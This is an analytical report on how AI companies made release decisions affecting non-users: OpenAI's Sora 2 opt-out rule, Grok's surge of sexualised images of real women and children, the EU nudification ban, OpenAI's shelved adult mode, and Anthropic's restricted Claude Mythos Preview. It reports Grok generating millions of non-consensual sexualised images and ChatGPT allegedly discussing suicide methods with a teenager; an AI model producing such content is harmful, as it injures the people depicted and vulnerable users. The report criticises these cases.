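Users who lost GPT-4o could protest as customers, but image and video generators also affect people who never use them, because a user can request someone else's face, body or creative work. OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator, at the end of September 2025. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. When film studios and talent agencies objected to Sora 2, OpenAI promised within days to introduce a new rule. The people in Grok's pictures waited longer and received a weaker response.

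### Sora 2 and its two defaults

OpenAI released Sora 2 with a video-sharing app that reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Real people had to opt in to being depicted. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reports that Sora 2 would not generate recognisable public figures without their consent, and that people could control who used their "cameo", a likeness of themselves. Fictional characters could be used unless their owners opted out.

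An opt-in rule requires the company to get permission before using a character. An opt-out rule lets the company use it unless the copyright owner objects, so the owner has to hear about the tool, find out how to object, and do it again for the next tool. A film studio with a legal department can manage that, but an illustrator with one modestly popular character may not learn of the tool until a video of the character appears. OpenAI knew the weaknesses of opt-out schemes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* notes that the company had opposed opt-out proposals for AI training data, citing "significant implementation challenges".

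Users soon made videos such as one of SpongeBob as a dictator giving a speech. Cartoon Brew reports that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said that OpenAI was inviting "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits", according to CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025). On 3 October Altman promised rights holders control much like the opt-in for real people, including the power to exclude their characters altogether. He wrote in *Sora update #1* that the company had discussed the issue at length before launch, but that now that the product was out "we can do more than just theorize". OpenAI was in effect using the release to gather facts, to the detriment of the characters' owners.

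The opt-in rule for real people did not work perfectly either. Digital Watch's *New copyright settings announced for Sora 2 video generation* reports that the actor Bryan Cranston thanked OpenAI for blocking deepfakes of his likeness, which suggests the rule alone had not kept them out.

Some rights holders benefited from the change. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. But by January 2026 downloads had fallen by 45%, and Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites an estimate that the videos cost OpenAI $15 million a day. OpenAI announced the app's closure on 24 March. According to Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026), Disney's team had been working with OpenAI's on a Sora project the evening before and heard the news half an hour after the meeting. Neither company had paid the other. The Business &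 Human Rights Resource Centre, which carried Field (2026), *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, highlighted civil society groups' complaint that the closure gave no redress to people the videos had already harmed.

For the characters' owners, the Vroom–Yetton answers are fairly clear. The quality of OpenAI's rule mattered, but the company did not know how owners wanted people to use their characters, and Altman's post suggests that it did not know what to ask. It needed the owners to accept the rule because they could sue and it wanted licences from them, but it could not count on their acceptance. The owners did not share its interest in a popular app, and they disagreed among themselves: some liked the idea of "interactive fan fiction" and others wanted no part in it. In this case, the Vroom–Yetton rules prescribe consulting the owners as a group. OpenAI appears to have set the default itself and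 listened afterwards.

### Grok and the scale of the images

Grok has an account on X, and when users asked it to alter a picture, it posted the result publicly. Requests to undress or sexualise women and children multiplied in late December 2025, and interest rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, separately estimated how many of these images were sexualised.

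| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Evidence | 525,000 images, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | Random sample of 20,000, sorted with an AI tool |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
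| Result | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | 65%, or 3 million |

Neither total counts the people wronged. The Center included pictures of people in swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center did not separate altered photographs of real people from images created from text alone. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000, though sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. But even if only a tenth of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would be 180,000 in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

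A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, found that 81% of the people the images showed in "minimal attire" presented as women, according to Computer Weekly.

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. This cut the volume sharply, but paying users could still make abusive images. About a week later, X said that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

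Meanwhile, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue, and in severe cases a court can order a site blocked. When X announced tighter limits, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but kept the investigation open. In February it also described limits on how Britain's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots.

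The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 and investigated the company under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not concluded its investigation by early December 2026, eleven months after the surge.

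Under the Vroom–Yetton model, whether xAI had to consult the people in the pictures depends on whether it needed their acceptance. The quality of the decision mattered and these people did not share xAI's goals, so the rules exclude a joint decision. If xAI thought it knew enough and did not need their acceptance, it could decide alone. If a risk of serious harm makes their acceptance critical, xAI could not decide alone, even after gathering facts from them, and had to consult them individually or as a group. Nothing public suggests that it did.

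### Harm without leverage

OpenAI and xAI both released a feature that used other people's likenesses or creations, and the objectors' leverage explains much of the difference in how the companies responded. Studios could sue OpenAI, and OpenAI wanted to do business with them. xAI needed nothing from the woman who wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised image of herself on 5 January, because the feature worked whether or not she accepted it. The survey by Kallina and colleagues showed that few developers seek out such people.

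The measures a company watches can also improve while the harm grows. On 6 January, during the surge, X's head of product said that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, but did not mention the images. In the flattery episode, OpenAI's ratings at least came from people the model might harm. The people depicted in Grok's images gave no ratings, and the users who requested the images presumably got what they wanted.

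A defender of the contingency model could argue, with some justification, that xAI answered the model's questions badly. On this view, xAI needed acceptance from regulators, if not from the women, and a competent executive would have foreseen investigations and national blocks. A company that thinks further ahead will involve more people. But under the model, protection for the people depicted still depends on whether somebody powerful notices and takes their side. Governments reacted to pictures that anyone could see. Users of Grok's app could make similar pictures privately, and X's restrictions did not prevent that.

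Counting harm to outsiders as part of the decision's quality would not have required xAI to consult anyone either, because it hardly lacked information. Sites that digitally undress people in photographs had existed for years. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which looks more like a choice about priorities than a lack of knowledge.

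### From Grok to the EU ban

In November 2025, before the Grok surge, the European Parliament called for action against "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The idea quickly became law after the outcry over Grok. In March 2026 the Parliament added a ban to its position on a set of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). Member states agreed in May, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

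The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make such material. A developer also breaks it if the material is a foreseeable and repeatable result that users can get without significant technical modification, and the developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second test matters for general-purpose models, whose makers can always say that they intended something else. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

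The ban does not cover all the images that prompted it. Its list of intimate parts includes genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and the regulation's preamble excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that do not reveal those parts. *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a UA.News summary of a Politico report, mentions Grok's fake images of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. Many such pictures of adults would fall outside the ban, though other laws may apply.

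The rules have another weak point for features like Grok's. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the AI Act's preamble makes the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for judging the system. X left Grok out of a report of this type. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest AI providers for the Commission, can still investigate for itself.

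Enforcement started slowly. On the first day, researchers at the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had yet to appoint regulators. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, people can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

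Not all campaigners welcomed the law. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues that lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong procedure when the AI Act already provided a review process for new prohibitions. Vergnolle doubts that new rules were the right response while the Commission had yet to enforce the existing ones against X. The two objections are in tension because a slower procedure would have left people relying for longer on the law that the Commission had been slow to enforce.

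### Consent, assessment, representatives and liability

Opt-in consent protects people most strongly because each of them can refuse the use of their own face or body. None of the five decision processes allows this, since they all concern the release as a whole. Opt-in consent also needs no committee to speak for the people depicted, but it is hard to check. A filter can recognise famous faces, but nobody has a list of everyone else, so a developer that took opt-in seriously would refuse to change any real person's body or clothing until that person had proved who they were and agreed. For systems intended to make intimate images, the EU's rules call for a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating consent. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* quotes critics who want the rules to go further, including the researcher Silvia Semenzin, who argues that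 whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence.

An impact assessment forces a company to think about non-users before release, but X's reports show that this achieves little when the company chooses what to assess. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave built-in services out of their assessments. EDRi worries about a similar gap in the AI Act's fundamental rights assessments, which organisations may partly complete by citing their data protection paperwork. That paperwork could cover whether a company is allowed to process a photograph without addressing whether the result would humiliate the person in it.

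Representatives can supply some of what an assessment leaves out. No developer can find everyone whose photograph a stranger might upload, but groups that support victims of image abuse know which pictures cause harm and how they spread. Semenzin notes that ideas of intimacy differ between cultures, and a group with varied members could warn a developer that a picture the developer considers mild would ruin someone's life elsewhere. Such groups cannot consent on anyone's behalf, though, and they must be able to criticise the company safely. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

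Liability influences even companies that would otherwise ignore the people depicted, by making them pay for harm. Its effect depends on how much of the harm they pay for. Suppose a feature earns $20 million and does $100 million of harm to people in its pictures. If victims who win in court recover only a fiftieth of that harm, the company pays $2 million and still profits. Damages and fines together would have to exceed a fifth of the harm to make the release unprofitable. Few victims will sue, because many never find the picture or cannot identify who made it. Most of the penalty therefore has to come from regulators' fines, which don't compensate victims.

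Strict liability could also punish careful developers. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin organisation that campaigns on automated decisions, argued that developers who take proper precautions should not be liable when a stranger jailbreaks their model, especially if they publish their models openly. The EU's test of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards partly addresses this concern. What counts as adequate is still undecided, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began. Both victims' groups and the companies can respond.

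## ChatGPT's adult mode: advisers who objected

OpenAI had outside specialists to consult about its plan to let ChatGPT write erotica, a feature that became known as adult mode, whereas the people in Grok's pictures had nobody to speak for them when xAI released its feature. In January 2026, OpenAI's advisers reportedly opposed the plan unanimously. The company kept working on it and shelved it only in late March, by which time staff and investors had objected too.

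### Eight advisers and one post

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The company was under pressure over the suicide that April of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. His family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it had already consulted many of the experts informally, for example on how to notify parents whose teenager might be in distress.

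The council had eight members. David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital and Mathilde Cerioli of the nonprofit everyone.AI study how technology affects children. Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, David Mohr of Northwestern University and Sara Johansen of Stanford work on technology and mental health. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College, creates digital games for mental health. Andrew Przybylski is a professor of human behaviour and technology, and Robert Ross is a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation in California. None was a specialist in suicide prevention, which Ars Technica noted in the headline of an article reposted by the site aggregoctt, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six members, omitting Johansen and Przybylski without explanation.

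OpenAI asked the council to advise it, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It did not promise to publish the council's advice, to show members its test results, or to answer them in writing.

Hours after the announcement, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes his explanation that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many users without them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that Altman had not warned OpenAI's staff, and that the timing frustrated some of them. The council had met once, the week before, to get to know the teams it would advise. Its members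 had no meeting at which to debate the plan before Altman committed the company to a date.

### The January meeting

According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder and other outlets, when OpenAI briefed the council in January, members said that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in unhealthy ways, and that minors would find ways around any barrier. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it intended to go ahead anyway.

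Some employees shared these worries and expected compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and withdrawal from real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, also opposed the plan, and OpenAI later fired her. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI says the dismissal concerned a sex discrimination complaint against her and had nothing to do with adult mode. Beiermeister denies the allegation.

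The council's unanimous objection deserves some weight because OpenAI chose the members, and companies seldom appoint advisers they expect to object. But the eight members discussed the plan in the same meeting, so their opinions were not fully independent. Most had spent their careers on children's development or mental illness, which prepared them to see how the feature could hurt someone, and none was there to represent adults who wanted it.

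### Twelve per cent of a hundred million

Keeping minors out depended on software that estimates a user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that bases its estimate on how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user has stated. If the model classifies the user as under 18, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies extra protections, including a block on sexual role play. An adult misclassified as under 18 can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

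The Journal found that, at one point in testing, the software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that around 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week.

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million minors treated as adults

If one in twenty of the minors misclassified as adults had asked for erotica, that would be 600,000 a week. Even an error rate of 1%, far lower than the one in the test, would misclassify a million minors as adults.

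The same result can look reassuring when expressed as a share of the accounts the software treated as adult. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so about 800 million were adults. If the software had recognised every one of them, minors would have made up only 1.5% of those accounts. A company could then truthfully say that more than 98% of its adult service's users were adults.

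OpenAI could have caught more minors by setting its software to flag more users, but it would also have wrongly flagged more adults. If it wrongly flagged 5% of adults, 40 million people would have had to send a selfie or accept a teenager's ChatGPT. Some adults were already complaining of this in March, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Requiring every user of adult mode to prove their age would have fitted Altman's phrase "verified adults" better, but it would also have created a record of who had asked for erotica. OpenAI replied that its software performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, Engadget reports. Industry standards are a weak defence because a small service with the same error rate would expose far fewer children.

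### Two dates missed

OpenAI missed Altman's December launch date after a "code red" memo told teams to concentrate on ChatGPT's core functions, Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. OpenAI then aimed for the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch without setting a new date, saying that it had work that was a higher priority for more users and that it still believed in "treating adults like adults".

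On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. Engineers had trouble teaching models to write erotica after training them for years to avoid it. Training data with sexual content also led the models to produce scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", as quoted in The Next Web's summary of the report. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any product decision. When the news agency AFP asked, OpenAI said it had "nothing further to add", according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

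Much of this story rests on unnamed sources.

| Point | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Erotica for verified adults from December 2025 | Altman's public post |
| Delay in early March to work on higher priorities | OpenAI's statement to Axios |
| Plan on hold until OpenAI has done long-term research | OpenAI's statement to the Financial Times |
| Council unanimous against the plan, and told it would go ahead | Wall Street Journal report |
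| 12% of minors taken for adults | Wall Street Journal report; OpenAI replied in general terms |
| Illegal scenarios in test output; staff and investors' objections | Financial Times report |

OpenAI had not revived the plan by the autumn. On 6 September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. Meanwhile, OpenAI had tightened the rules for teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version launched in August that uses no romantic language and into which OpenAI automatically enrols everyone it detects as under 18. In October, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The company's next announcement on sexual content, in November,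 was about detecting child abuse images, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*.

### Which objection counted

The council's objection did not stop the plan in January, so something must have changed by late March. The Journal had made the advice public, and OpenAI could no longer launch without explaining why it had ignored its own experts. The training problems had also become clear, and a feature that produces illegal scenes can't launch whatever advisers think of it. Investors had raised doubts, and OpenAI was cutting back its consumer products, closing Sora and scaling back shopping in ChatGPT in the same few days.

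Gus Hurwitz, a technology law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he would see OpenAI's retreat first as "a pure business decision" (*What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means*, 2026). He said that a company courting investors does not want to frighten them with legal or political uncertainty. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed instead to growing public pressure over children's safety and mental health. These explanations overlap, since public pressure costs investors money when it leads to lawsuits.

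The dates best fit a commercial explanation for OpenAI's decision to stop. However, OpenAI cited emotional attachment, which the council had warned about. Either the advisers slowly persuaded the company, or it found their concern a more respectable reason to give than little commercial benefit. The public record doesn't settle which. The difference matters because, if OpenAI stopped only because the feature was not worth the trouble, adult mode could return as soon as expected revenue rose or the age software improved, with the council's main objection still unanswered.

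### The adults who wanted it

Adults also had a stake in the decision. Erotic fiction is legal and long-established, and a private text about invented characters does not expose anyone as Grok's altered photographs did. The day after the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the feature to R-rated films, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is becoming more human again*. A company that refuses a lawful request from 800 million adults to protect a minority makes a moral choice for all of them. Adults it turns away can also go to services with weaker safeguards. Fortune (2025) mentions Character.ai, Replika and a sexualised character that xAI had added to Grok.

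In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. LLMBase, a website that covers AI models, reports that participants supported erotica for consenting adults, and that OpenAI postponed any change until it had done more research. Seven weeks later Altman announced the feature and its release date. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that participants had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. Their support therefore shows that many adults don't object to erotica in itself, but not that they would accept it if 12 million minors were misclassified.

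OpenAI had a commercial interest in arguing for adults' freedom. Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, and he announced it amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. That does not make the argument wrong, but it meant that adult users' advocate was a company that profits from their attachment. These users were unlikely to organise as GPT-4o's admirers did, since few people want to put their name to a petition for erotica.

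OpenAI might have served both sides better by separating AI erotica from romantic relationships with an AI, which adult mode combined. After Altman's announcement, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media that people often confuse the two. She was more worried about the relationships because they could leave users vulnerable to the company. The council's warning about dependence applies most to a chatbot that remembers a user and plays a lover every night, and much less to one that writes a love scene for a novelist. Allowing the erotica but forbidding the relationships would not have satisfied everybody. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, wanted to keep erotic role play with chatbots from adults as well as minors. The age problem would also have remained.

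### What gives advice weight

OpenAI did use the council's advice on other matters. Individual members helped it choose which parental controls to build first and shaped the wording of its messages to families. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits the council with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. As with the withdrawal of GPT-4o, the company listened to advice about how to carry out decisions it had already made. With adult mode, the question was whether to launch it at all, and advisers have much less influence over that once the chief executive has named a month for the launch.

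Advice therefore has to come before the public commitment. If OpenAI had briefed the council in September, it could have dropped the idea without any loss, but by January it would have had to back down in public.

Advisers also need to see the evidence. The published accounts don't establish whether the council saw the 12% result. Members who had seen it could have not only predicted that minors would get access but also proposed a condition, such as no launch until the error rate stayed below a set figure for three months. A condition is harder to dismiss than a warning because anyone can check whether the company has met it. The company can also answer the objection by meeting the condition.

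Publishing the advice would let outsiders see when a company overrides it. The public learned of the council's view only through a leak, two months late. But if every objection will reach the press, executives may tell advisers less or choose less critical ones. A company could reduce that risk by waiting to publish the advice until it launches the feature or abandons the plan, and by leaving out details that would help people get around safeguards.

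Finally, the person who decides should have to answer advisers in writing. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had something closer to this when the company created it in 2024. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI was then to publish an update on those it had adopted, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI could still reject a recommendation without disclosing it. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, while the well-being council has no formal route to the board. A duty to respond would have required a named person at OpenAI to explain why 12 million misclassified minors was an acceptable number, or why the figure was out of date, without giving the council a veto.

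The Vroom–Yetton model prescribes consulting the council as a group in this case. The quality of the decision mattered, and OpenAI lacked information about what months of sexual conversation do to people. The problem was unstructured, because the company could measure errors in age prediction but could not list what it needed to know about attachment. The advisers, chosen to protect well-being, also did not fully share OpenAI's interest in growth. The January meeting resembled a group consultation, but OpenAI had already announced the feature and told members it would go ahead, so for them the process was closer to OpenAI deciding alone. If a risk of serious harm makes acceptance critical, the model also prescribes a group consultation with parents and teenagers, because they could not be expected to accept the plan and would disagree with one another. No published account describes such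 a consultation.

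## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer withholds a model and picks its partners

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview from the start, whereas OpenAI had promised adult mode before hearing the objections. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model, its most capable at the time, and said it would not release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations it had chosen.

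Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview was the first the company had published without making the model generally available. It attributes the decision to withhold the model largely to its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which can help defenders repair their own systems but can also help attackers break into other people's. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that this skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training. Other developers' models will therefore probably acquire it too.

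No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. The company says in the card that the decision did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, and it judged that those risks remained low. Another developer with the same policy and test results could have put the model on sale.

### Fifty organisations, then two hundred

Anthropic called the restricted programme Project Glasswing. Its launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners. Six are large technology companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Broadcom), and the others are the chip designer NVIDIA, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could use the model only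 for cybersecurity and were to share what they learned as far as they were able. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October the company moved Glasswing members into a wider programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply.

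By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives the number of flaws that a person had confirmed in the more than 1,000 open-source projects Anthropic scanned itself, but not in the full set.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
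| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that were also high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was right about nine times in ten that a flaw existed, but only about six times in ten that it was serious. If the partners' total includes unchecked ratings like these, the true number of serious flaws could be nearer 6,000. The last two rows matter more. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Although Anthropic points out that most of the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had not yet passed, and that it probably missed some patches, finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them.

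### Who heard before the announcement

Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic had also given it to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its own risk assessment. Digital Watch's claim that no independent technical authority had access beforehand therefore looks mistaken. Anthropic told Platformer that it had also briefed senior American officials. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* mentions the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend banks, power plants and other essential services, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was in touch with the company a few weeks before the announcement, according to a Politico article reposted by O Voo do Corvo (2026).

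Open-source developers had some representation through the Linux Foundation. Maintainers of several projects, including the OpenBSD operating system, received reports of flaws and fixed them before the announcement. But a maintainer who receives such a report learns about one bug and gets no say in who can use the model that found it.

European institutions had more difficulty getting access. The European Commission tried for weeks and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Members of the European Parliament invited Anthropic to discuss the risks, but the company declined, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the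 EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join.

Access was uneven even in Washington. The National Security Agency was using the model in April, while CISA had received a briefing but no access, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Defense One (2026) reports that CISA got the model about two months after the announcement. The House Homeland Security Committee received a briefing in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). No published account describes Anthropic consulting hospitals, local governments or the public before it chose the partners.

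Of the five decision processes, "gather facts and decide" fits best. Testers measured the model, partners reported how well it worked, and Anthropic decided. A briefing in which only the company shares information doesn't even count as gathering facts. Anthropic mentions "ongoing discussions" with American officials, which may have gone further, but neither side has said that the company asked officials whether to release the model or who should get it first.

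By June the process was closer to individual consultation. Anthropic says that the expansion followed several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that in late April the White House opposed a plan to go from about 50 organisations to about 120. Officials were concerned about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without slowing the government's own use. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing further partners with officials. The eventual expansion was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed.

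### The case for deciding alone

Secrecy was a good reason to keep the group of partners small, but it did not require choosing mainly large American companies. A public consultation would have revealed to attackers that a large stock of unknown flaws existed while more than 99% of them were still unpatched. It would also have advertised a model worth stealing. These risks are the strongest reason a developer can have for not consulting. But dozens of organisations already knew about the model and its purpose, and news of it got out anyway in late March, when a mistake in Anthropic's content management system exposed a draft announcement. Discussing which industries should come first, or who should judge applications, would not have revealed any flaws.

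Defenders also needed a head start. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that models anyone can download would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. On that estimate, a month of consultation before granting any access would have used up a sixth of that lead. But Anthropic could have let the first partners begin and consulted others about the next group while they worked. This would have interrupted little work, because repairs lagged far behind discoveries.

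No law gave the decision to anyone else. Digital Watch notes that Anthropic had no binding duty even to notify a government. The EU's AI Office could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August. CISA, the obvious US agency to choose which infrastructure came first, had lost more than a third of its staff, and the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The case for having a public body pick the partners in April depends on identifying one that could have done it in time.

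Withholding a model is easier to correct than releasing one. If Anthropic had been too cautious, it could have opened access a month later, but it could not have undone break-ins that a release had made possible. This argument supports the decision not to release the model, but not the choice of partners, because an organisation left off the list stayed exposed in the meantime.

### The objections to Anthropic's list

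Schneier, in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, credits Anthropic with trying to act responsibly, but objects that a private company made "unilateral decisions" about which critical infrastructure to defend first. He argues that the company will miss things and that the people harmed by the omissions never had a say. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access so that the model would not distort competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners.

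Anthropic defends its choice of first partners on the grounds that they maintain software nearly everyone uses. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, a small clinic benefits without taking part in Glasswing. This reasoning works well for shared software but poorly for systems built for a single water company or regional health service, which nobody else will scan. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect also favours large organisations, even though an attack on one hospital could kill patients while affecting far fewer than 100 million people.

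*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, such as vetting experts and controlling how they use the most capable versions. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. At launch, Anthropic described its chosen partners only broadly, as organisations responsible for critical software. The June announcement gave a clearer test, and the October programme let people apply. Anthropic still judges the applications, although it suggested in April that an independent body might be the best home for such work in the medium term. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, thought it absurd that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American lab for a seat.

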